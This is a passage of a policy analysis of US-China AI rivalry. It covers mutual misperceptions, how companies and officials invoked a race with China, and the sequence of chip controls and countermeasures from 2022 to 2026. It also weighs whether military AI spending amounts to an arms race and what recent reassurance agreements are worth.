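Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, says that talks stall because Western security officials expect rules and openness to build trust gradually, whereas Chinese officials more often want trust before they cooperate. If she is right, an American might offer a small exchange as a first step while a Chinese official considered it premature, and each could then think the other was not serious. Yoder and Haynes's experiment showed that small first steps can help wary players identify each other, but only if both sides are willing to take them.

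In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) thinks the two countries do not have to trust each other before cooperating on AI safety. She suggests that they begin by sharing information about AI accidents and agreeing on basic safety principles for high-risk uses. She also faults her own government for not publicly setting out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, which left Americans to shape much of it.

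Qi (2026) of Peking University, in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, thinks the rivalry is not simply a security dilemma, because both countries want to use AI to change the balance in their favour. Qi still wants a channel through which they could quickly check whether an AI-related incident was real, faked or spreading. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University expected little more than a statement of principles from the September summit, and thought that going further might take an accident or a crisis.

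Many of these ideas come up in track-two dialogues, which are unofficial meetings of academics, retired officials and other experts. Tsinghua's centre and the Brookings Institution have run one on AI since October 2019, and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Its participants have produced three reports on terminology, which are useful because translators disagree on whether a Chinese plan mentions AGI. Members of both delegations also jointly wrote Brookings' paper *AI risks from non-state actors*.

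Track-two dialogues attract people who already favour talking, so they are a poor guide to what hardliners in either government think. American officials also allege that China sends spies to these dialogues. Reports of what participants said can be hard to check. For example, *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) relies on an unnamed expert from a leading Chinese university, who told a meeting in Tokyo that AGI was not driving party policy. Readers cannot tell how close the expert is to policymakers.

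Censorship affects the public record too. A scholar in China risks little by saying that America wants to contain the country, but more by saying that the party has misunderstood American policy. Ten Chinese articles that allege containment may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem, whereas Xiao's criticism of Beijing deserves extra attention. Xiao and Qi wrote in English, partly to persuade their readers. The 140 military articles were in Chinese and meant for other specialists, but they were published openly and did not represent the army's official position.

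### Which Chinese beliefs are accurate?

| Chinese belief | Who has expressed it | American evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Washington wants to stay ahead of China in AI | Xiao, Lu Chuanying, *Global Times* | Strong |
| American models have greatly improved at finding and exploiting software flaws | Chen | Strong |
| Washington wants to hold back China's development in general | *Global Times*; many Chinese observers, according to Xiao | Mixed |
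| American calls for a slowdown are a ploy | *Global Times* | Weak |
| Washington has been preparing for AGI since 2016 | Lu Chuanying | Mostly contradicts it |

Chinese officials who believe that Washington wants to stay ahead are accepting what American officials have said openly. In September 2022, three weeks before the new export controls, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said that the United States had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

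Chen's view of American hacking ability is also well founded. The best American models easily beat Kimi K3 in the British and American hacking tests of July 2026. This doesn't show that the United States plans to use that ability, but Chen, as minister of state security, would be careless to ignore it.

The belief that Washington wants to hold back China's whole development is harder to judge. American officials denied it when they imposed the 2022 controls, but the restricted chips also train commercial models, so the controls slow those too. But Washington later relaxed its rules on Nvidia's H200 chip, which a government determined to hold back China's whole development would probably not have done.

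The clearest mistake in *Global Times* is to treat Americans who disagree as parts of one plan. Its experts said that both Amodei's call for a slowdown and the US government's refusal of one were meant to contain China. If a proposal and its rejection both count as proof of containment, an observer can learn nothing from either. Jervis described this tendency to see an adversary as more unified than it is, and Trump's talk of a conspiracy shows how divided the Americans were. The newspaper was partly right, however, because Amodei, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson all wanted America to stay ahead, even though they disagreed about slowing down.

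Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, makes a different error in his contribution to the collection by Xiao and colleagues. He writes that the United States began systematically laying the groundwork for AGI in 2016 with the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. But that report agreed with experts who thought general AI was at least decades away, and said that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. Lu also writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, although the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 probably does.

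Chinese experts also accuse Americans of mirror imaging. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told *Global Times* that Americans expect a country that gets ahead to push them down because they would do the same. He may be right about some Americans, but Chinese observers could be making the same mistake. The Communist Party talks about seizing the initiative in global technological competition, and people used to that language may assume that an American safety proposal is a move in that competition.

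Nothing Amodei has written since would change their minds. In a second essay, on 30 November, he still opposed a pause and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would rather the United States paused its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then tried to negotiate. A pause would be a much more credible signal than an essay, because a government that wanted only to stay ahead would be very unlikely to stop first with a lead of about three months.

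## How US companies and officials have used the claim of a race with China

*Global Times* accuses American executives of using AI safety as cover for national advantage, while some American critics say executives use national advantage as cover for their own interests. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 investigation by the AI publication Transformer, examines how companies have used the argument that the US is in a race with China. In it, the Johns Hopkins researcher Samm Sacks describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

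The accusation combines three claims: that the warnings were false, that the people giving them had reason to know it, and that the warnings changed policy. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company can profit from a true warning and a dishonest warning can fail to change policy.

### How scholars identify threat inflation

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, studied how the Bush administration won support for invading Iraq. He gives four signs that a speaker is inflating a threat and not just being cautious:

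- The claims go beyond anything disinterested experts would find plausible.
- The speaker assumes the worst on several questions that have little to do with one another.
- The speaker applies a lower standard of proof to alarming evidence than to reassuring evidence.
- The argument is circular. Officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostility as evidence that he had banned weapons, and cited the weapons as evidence of his hostility.

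Kaufmann also argued that public debate failed to correct the claims partly because the White House controlled the intelligence. In October 2002 it released part of an estimate on Iraqi weapons but kept 40 caveats and dissents secret. Iraqi exiles who stood to gain from Hussein's fall bolstered the claims by supplying some of the main stories about his weapons, and the US government paid them for information. Few politicians or journalists wanted to look soft on national security, so rebuttals were weak. A year after the invasion, 57% of Americans still believed Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction.

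The Cato Institute chapter on threat inflation also gives an economic reason why rebuttals are weak. A few groups get most of the benefits of an expansive foreign policy, while its costs are spread so widely that hardly anyone organises against it.

In Kaufmann's account, a faction that keeps losing on one issue can also shift the debate to a second issue that divides its opponents. Between 1800 and 1856, the American parties that represented commerce and industry won only two of 15 presidential elections. They began to win when slavery replaced economic policy as the main issue, because slavery split the Democrats. Similarly, someone who favours AI safety tests may oppose them once the question becomes whether China will win. Shifting the debate is not dishonest in itself, because the second issue may be more important. Slavery mattered more than tariffs, and competition with China may matter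 more than a particular safety rule.

Other scholars explain exaggerated threats without assuming bad faith. In *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, Thrall and Cramer (2009) group the explanations into four kinds. Realists think leaders focus on the worst case because they cannot know what rivals intend. Psychologists blame errors of judgement, scholars of domestic politics blame the rewards of raising an alarm, and constructivists point to a society's identity and values. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, for example, traces talk of an AI arms race partly to racial ideas about China.

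Realists also doubt that anyone can usually tell at the time which estimates are implausible, and this weakens Kaufmann's first test. In *Selling the Market Short* (2005), the political scientist Ronald Krebs and Kaufmann offer competing explanations of the Iraq debate.

### What would prove more than a motive

A motive is weak evidence of dishonesty because almost everyone in the AI debate has one. People also tend to believe what suits them, which psychologists call a motivated bias. Thrall and Cramer note that this bias can lead self-serving leaders to sincerely believe they are serving the nation.

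Better evidence would show that a speaker repeated a claim after learning that it was wrong. According to Kaufmann, the CIA told White House officials that a story about Iraq buying uranium from Niger was baseless, and they were still repeating it nearly a year later. A private admission, such as Robert Cooper's about using Japan to get money for DARPA, would also be better evidence. If a speaker could give no source for a specific claim, that would be evidence too, though less conclusive.

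Showing that the claim influenced policy requires separate evidence. Ideally, records would show that a decision-maker relied on the claim and would otherwise have chosen differently. At a minimum, the claim has to come before the decision. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, then said R1 showed that Trump had been right. R1 is very unlikely to have caused the decision, though it may have been a good argument for it.

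### Altman's reported "AGI Manhattan Project"

The most specific allegation, reported by the *New Yorker*, is that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 that Beijing had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company could match it only with billions of dollars from the government. Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, according to Kanchwala's *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026). When officials asked Altman for his source, he replied, "I've heard things", according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*.

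If the report is accurate, Altman made an alarming claim that he could not support, which is threat inflation whether or not he believed it. The claim was also probably false, because no such project has come to light since, and sceptics found Chinese computing power still scattered among small data centres in 2025.

The report doesn't prove that Altman lied. Futurism writes that one official concluded Altman had made it all up, but the official is quoted as saying only that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman could have believed the claim and still used it that way. The story also rests on a single magazine investigation, which the other outlets repeat.

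None of these accounts reports that OpenAI got the money. No one has linked his claim to the congressional commission's 2024 proposal for an American project of the same kind.

### The 2021 commission and the chip controls

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had much more influence. Congress created it as an advisory body, Eric Schmidt chaired it, and many of its members came from the technology industry. In its 2021 report, the commission said that China's "plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

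The US government imposed its main chip controls the following year. Transformer, citing *Wired*, reports that the key work on them was done by a few people who had overlapped at Georgetown's CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had served on the commission and had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. His career suggests that he was motivated more by conviction than by commercial interest.

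*A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by the technology analyst Paul Triolo in the Cairo Review, describes how these officials went from worrying about the misuse of advanced AI in general to worrying, in 2021 and 2022, about what China in particular might do if it reached AGI first. If Triolo is right, a belief about Chinese aims and the value of AGI helped produce the controls. That fits the timing, since prominent Americans were then starting to underestimate Chinese models.

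The commission's warning that China could overtake the United States within a decade may still prove right, and Chinese models have come much closer to American ones since 2021. No published evidence shows that the commission's members doubted what they wrote.

Pentagon contractors gave similar warnings. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The figure is hard to check because Transformer, which reported it, does not specify what spending he meant. Scale had won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022, and the department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale therefore had a stake in the argument, though these figures do not show that such warnings led to the deal or the larger budget requests.

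### China as an argument against regulation

Companies were citing competition with China to argue against regulation before most Americans had heard of large language models. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave America behind its Chinese competitors. He was testifying about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

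Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release, made the same argument. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost, not by how people would use them. The bill never took effect, so the website's prediction can't be tested.

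According to Transformer, OpenAI's 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and let companies train models on copyrighted work. This resembles Kaufmann's second sign, because OpenAI used one threat to justify measures that have little in common. But some of the links are reasonable, since American developers would be at a disadvantage if they had to license books that Chinese developers could train on without a licence.

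The finished plan opened by saying that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI, and it proposed fewer regulations, faster construction and more government purchases of AI. OpenAI got much of what it asked for. However, the administration was already moving that way, and officials such as Sacks had their own ties to the industry, so the similarity between OpenAI's requests and the plan does not show who persuaded whom.

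Companies and investors have since used the argument in elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that has raised more than $100 million. It opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", a phrase too vague to be true or false. Meta launched two committees of its own and funds the American Edge Project, which has run advertisements about the race.

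### The executive order of May 2026

On 21 May 2026 the White House cancelled a signing ceremony for an order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before it was due to start. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who gave another reason, that Trump "just hates regulation".

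*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the draft order only invited companies to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. The draft stated that nothing in it authorised compulsory licensing. Sacks, who had left his White House post, called Trump that morning and reportedly passed on fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead. Semafor reported that Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had also helped persuade the White House to delay the order, while OpenAI supported the order. Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed for the delay, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

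The argument about China had some basis. The draft let the government have a model for up to 90 days before release, and measurements that spring put the best Chinese model only two to eight months behind. But companies could decline to take part, and those that took part could keep working on their next model during the review.

Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). A summary by the law firm McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, says companies may share a model up to 30 days before other partners receive it. The objections delayed the order by 12 days and may have shortened the review, but nobody has shown that the argument about China mattered more than Trump's general dislike of regulation.

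| Claim | Was it false? | Did its maker have reason to know? | Did it change policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2017: China has an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Probably | He reportedly named no source; no proof that he knew it was false | No sign of it |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021: China could overtake the US within a decade | Not established | Not established | Probably, through the chip controls |
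| Campaign against SB 1047, 2024: the bill would let China take the lead | Untestable | Not established | Not established; the governor gave other reasons |
| OpenAI, 2025: its proposals are needed to beat China | Not established; varies by proposal | Not established | Not established; the plan matched many of its requests |
| Leading the Future: some policies would give China superiority | Too vague to judge | Not established | Not established |
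| Trump, May 2026: the order could harm the US lead | Lead real, harm doubtful | Not established | Delay established; the role of the China argument is not |

### Who gains from playing the danger down

Nvidia has the opposite interest from companies that want China kept short of chips, because it loses sales whenever Washington tightens the controls. It has called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Tran (2025), a technology blogger, describes a talk that December in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the United States was "generations ahead" in chips but warned that anyone who thought China could not manufacture was "missing a big idea". Both statements help Nvidia, because a long American lead makes sales look safe, while a capable China makes a ban look pointless if Chinese chipmakers would fill the gap. Kaufmann's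 warning about double standards of evidence should apply to reassuring claims like these as much as to alarming ones.

Other companies' interests are mixed. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has opposed stronger export controls. Meta also pays for advertisements about the Chinese threat, even though its trade group resists one of the main measures against that threat. Meta may sincerely think that controls backfire, but its position also suits a company that wants fewer rules of any kind.

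Anthropic wants tighter controls, which would slow its Chinese competitors. It has also called for slower AI development, which would restrain its own work and is hard to explain by commercial interest alone. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks warnings of catastrophe help AI companies even so, by making the technology seem immensely powerful and strengthening the case for keeping it from China.

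US officials have used the idea of a race to justify contradictory policies. Biden's officials took winning to mean reaching AGI first, so they restricted chip exports. Sacks took it to mean the world running on American technology, so he preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the new emphasis on exports partly to American technology companies looking abroad for profits. Since officials could cite the race for either policy, their choice must have depended on something else, such as whether they expected AGI soon.

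Transformer has interests too, and it discloses them. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded CSET and RAND, which the article lists among the groups that shaped Biden's policy. The article is largely based on a paper by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, which Rendall and colleagues cite as *When the Chips Are Down*. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already called the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Because the article collects striking examples, it shows how companies have used the argument but not how often it worked.

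### The case for the people giving the warnings

Some self-interested warnings were accurate. On 21 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". It linked to a letter about China's rapidly growing AI abilities. Wang had government contracts to protect, but he was right that Chinese AI was improving fast. That doesn't mean he was right about China's aims, or that his five-point plan was the best response.

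People can also profit by investing according to what they already believe. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, with much of it in energy companies, chips and data centres. Someone who really expected superintelligence within a few years would invest in much the same things, though critics can still say that he profits from fear of China.

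Much of the alarm may have started with governments and policy commentators rather than companies. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, finds that the main driver is that they treat AI as a matter of national security. It also reports critics' charge that the narrative exaggerates Chinese capabilities and serves commercial interests.

Debate over China and AI has been livelier than debate over Iraq was, though many politicians share the same premise. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes a common belief that American AI companies advance the nation's values. At the May 2025 hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes. But Chan testified to Congress that China was running several different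 AI races. In May 2026 more than 60 figures from Trump's movement asked him to require testing of advanced models.

Outsiders can test Chinese open-weight models themselves, so no one controls the evidence as the White House did in 2002. They still depend on American companies for most of the evidence about distillation, and on governments for secret intelligence. Officials may have good classified grounds for warnings that look exaggerated in public. But in the one case described here where intelligence officials reportedly checked a company's claim, they did not believe it.

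## Moves and countermoves since the 2022 chip controls

Officials can warn about China at little risk, but export controls reduce companies' sales and invite retaliation, so what governments have done since 2022 is some evidence of what they really fear. In a spiral, each side would adopt new measures mostly in response to the other's last ones. A measure that officials had planned years earlier, or took to satisfy critics at home, is much weaker evidence of a spiral.

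| Date | Act | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | US restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | Fear of what China would do with AI; no single Chinese act |
| July 2023 | China requires licences to export gallium and germanium | Response to American, Dutch and Japanese controls |
| 17 Oct 2023 | US restricts slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China | Response to Nvidia's workaround |
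| 20 Oct 2023 | China requires licences to export more types of graphite | Probably a response |
| May 2024 | China sets up a third national chip fund | Existing policy, perhaps enlarged |
| 2–3 Dec 2024 | US blacklists 140 more organisations; China bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Response, prepared in advance |
| Apr 2025 | China requires licences for seven rare earths | Response to Trump's tariffs |
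| May 2025 | US declines to enforce a worldwide chip licensing rule | Protests from industry and allies |
| Sept–Nov 2025 | US extends its blacklist to subsidiaries; China widens its rare earth controls; both suspend these measures for a year | Response, then a bargain |
| Dec 2025 | US agrees to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip; China limits imports | Commercial aims on both sides |
| July 2026 | Beijing reportedly considers limits on exporting AI models | Unclear |
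| Sept 2026 | US agencies accuse Chinese developers of distillation; Beijing denies it | Company complaints, perhaps sharpened by Kimi K3 |
| Nov 2026 | US restricts remote access to chips; Beijing threatens countermeasures | Closing a loophole, and pressure at home |

### Which acts were responses

China's restrictions on mineral exports are its clearest responses to the chip controls. China produces nearly all the world's gallium, which goes into some chips and radars. The Dutch government published its own limits on exports of chipmaking machines on 30 June 2023, after months of American pressure, and three days later Beijing announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. In December 2024 China's export ban came one day after the American restrictions. A ministry is unlikely to draft such a ban overnight, and China had passed a general export control law in 2020,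 so officials probably had the measure ready and were waiting for an occasion to use it.

China introduced export licensing for some rare earths in April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs. The move had little to do with AI, and counting it as part of the AI rivalry would exaggerate how much each side's AI measures provoked the other's.

China's chip subsidies are harder to classify. The national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The 2024 round looks like a response to the chip controls, but it also continues an earlier trend. The first two rounds were also five years apart, and the second was 1.47 times as large as the first. The same growth would have produced a round of about 300 billion yuan in 2024. On this crude estimate, the controls account for only about 44 billion yuan, or 13%, of the 2024 round.

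That figure could easily be too low. Washington had acted against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019, which may have enlarged the earlier fund. The controls also changed how companies spent their own money. Before then, Chinese AI developers could buy Nvidia's chips freely and had little reason to buy worse domestic ones.

Several American measures responded to companies rather than to the Chinese government. After October 2022, Nvidia designed slightly slower chips that fell just outside the rules and sold them in China, and Washington then restricted those chips too. DeepSeek trained V3 on them. When exporters look for gaps and regulators close them, the rules can keep escalating without either government becoming more afraid.

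The United States also reversed some of its measures, which a simple spiral does not predict. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chip exports worldwide and controlled the export of some models' weights. In May, amid protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

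The two governments came closest to a spiral in the autumn of 2025. On 29 September Washington extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, and ten days later Beijing widened its rare earth controls to cover some goods made abroad. Trump threatened new tariffs of 100%. But he and Xi met on 30 October, and both governments suspended their new measures for a year. In September 2026 negotiators discussed extending that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

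Little is known about the model export limits that Beijing was reportedly considering in July 2026. They might have been meant to copy American policy, gain leverage in negotiations or prevent misuse. If Beijing adopted any, they did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, China's strongest open-weight model, on 4 November. Two weeks later Washington formally dropped its own unenforced control on model weights.

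### The distillation accusation

American officials and companies had complained about distillation for some time before the NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed accusation so far on 8 September 2026. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and say it went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than saying the government directed it.

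The advisory is imprecise about dates. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released seven months after R1. Data from GPT-5 might have gone into later updates, but it could not have contributed to the original R1, which upset stock markets in January 2025. The agencies also say Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was less than six weeks old when Moonshot unveiled K3, so it probably affected only the last stages of training. The timing weakens the claim that copying was the core of DeepSeek's original success, but it does not show that the accusation is false, and the agencies may have unpublished evidence.

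Beijing denied the US claims of "malicious" AI distillation but did not retaliate. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" and called for more cooperation. Xi arrived in Washington two weeks later as planned.

On the day of the accusation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". If he was right, distillation costs American companies money but makes a Chinese lead less likely. The agencies, however, presented it as a threat to American technological leadership. Distillation could help China stay close, but it is hard to cite it as evidence that China is about to win.

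### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies had responded to the limits on buying chips partly by renting them in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule to stop this. Morrison Foerster explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which the department considers likely routes for diversion.

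"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips. In ChinaTalk's debate, the sceptic cited Chinese government targets of 1,024 chips per data centre as a sign that China was not racing, but the American rule treats a smaller number as a matter of national security.

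The Commerce Department's stated reason for the rule is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule had been coming for some time. Before it was published, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that it could help the department answer its critics, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense scrutiny by Congress. Long planning and domestic pressure explain the rule at least as well as anything Beijing did that autumn.

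China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders and promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way". Beijing does not appear to have taken countermeasures by early December. It may be waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule, because data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

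The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Bessent's Treasury had also negotiated the AI incident channel with Beijing. A Chinese official who saw the rule as deliberate White House policy would therefore have been right, unlike the governments that misread each other's agents in Samoa.

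### Three ways to read the sequence

The spiral model best fits China's effort to make its own chips, even if that effort began before 2022. A government that has lost a supplier once has good reason to expect to lose one again. This would also explain why Beijing limited imports of the H200 after Washington agreed to sell it. An expansionist state would be expected to take the chips and ask for more, while a reassured security seeker might have offered something in return. The limits suggest that Beijing did not trust the supply to last, cared more about protecting its chip industry, or both.

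The best evidence for the deterrence model in this sequence is a Chinese success, although Americans usually apply the model to China. Beijing threatened the supply of rare earths in October 2025, and Washington suspended its extended blacklist and then agreed to sell better chips. Firmness had worked, and a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that it would work again. There is less evidence that American firmness changed Chinese aims. Supporters of the controls can reply that they expected only to deny China the means to pursue those aims, and that an estimated sevenfold American advantage in AI compute suggests some success.

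Ordinary industrial rivalry explains much of the rest. Companies complain when competitors copy their products, and governments subsidise chipmakers without expecting war. The United States and Japan had a serious trade dispute over memory chips in the 1980s while remaining allies. The November rule exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States from the new licences in the five countries. These companies may be easier to supervise, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage over local data centre operators.

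The October 2022 controls fit the spiral and deterrence models about equally well. A government would have restricted chips whether it was facing a real aggressor or was frightened by a rival it had misread. Only evidence about China's aims can show which model applies, and the order of events does not provide it.

### Whether military spending amounts to an arms race

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that military competition in AI was real but did not meet the usual definition of an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states at the same time. The states must have roughly comparable strength and closely connected policies, and their rivalry, not domestic causes, must drive the growth. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation,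 and arms race growth at more than 10%, which can reach 20% or 25%.

Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions about strength and policy but clearly failed the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had estimated that American spending on military AI research and development was $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. For AI to raise that budget's growth from 5% to 10%, spending on it would have had to increase by $35 billion in a single year, seven times the existing amount.

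The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026 and more than $50 billion for drones and autonomous warfare in fiscal 2027. Its total request for 2027 is about $1.5 trillion, nearly 50% more than the year before, so American growth would easily pass Wallace's threshold if Congress approved all of it. But the request also covers ships, munitions and missile defence, and not every drone uses much AI. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have also given the Pentagon reasons unrelated to Chinese AI to buy drones.

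China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. With little inflation, that is faster than Wallace's normal rate but well short of an arms race. The official figure leaves out some military spending, and China does not publish how much its armed forces spend on AI. On the public numbers, one of the two states may now meet the test, but an arms race requires both to meet it.

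Private investment is far larger than the Pentagon's spending on AI. Four American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, which is close to the American defence budget of 2020. Scharre left private money out because most of it does not go into weapons. That was reasonable, because these companies are competing for customers, mostly with one another, and Wallace excluded growth with domestic causes. The same reasoning applies to state money for civilian industry, such as China's chip funds. But the exclusion is less clear-cut than it was in 2021, because commercial models can now carry out much of a cyberattack, and armed forces can buy access to them without paying for their development.

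A budget test could also miss competition over speed, which worried Scharre most. If one army lets machines choose targets faster than people can, its rival may feel obliged to do the same, and both could lose control of a war without spending much more. Scharre also feared that commanders who believed they were in a race would skip tests. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to keep to a schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so this kind of haste can occur without a foreign rival.

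### Attempts at reassurance

In November 2024 Biden and Xi jointly affirmed for the first time that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This gave officials a basis for further discussion after the unproductive Geneva talks that May. But the statement was weak evidence of peaceful intentions. Neither side offered inspections or gave up a weapon, Washington had already made the same commitment on its own in 2022, and even a very aggressive leader would want to keep the decision to start a nuclear war in his own hands.

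Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials think such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is an equally good reason to attend whether or not a government means to exploit what it learns, so attendance is weak evidence of its intentions.

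Xi's state visit to Washington that September produced the dialogue and the incident channel. The Chinese commerce ministry says the first AI dialogue had already taken place during trade talks a few days earlier. American officials had announced their plan for the channel before the leaders met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), so the summit itself added little on AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

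The two official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, but the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one refers to AI. The difference comes from Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI. A reader who took the American wording literally would think Beijing had agreed to negotiate over machines far more capable than people.

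The incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis. Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but by mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Setting up the channel requires no sacrifice, but a government that used it to report a dangerous failure in one of its own models would embarrass a leading company and reveal something about what that company could do. The other side would therefore learn much more from an early and honest warning than it did from the agreement.

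After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This goes well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024, and if both militaries complied, they would avoid the race for speed that Scharre described. Keeping the promise would be risky because the slower side could lose a battle, but neither side risks anything by making it. Voice of America did not find it in any written statement from the talks, "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to switching a system on, and no outsider can tell whether a person approved a strike.

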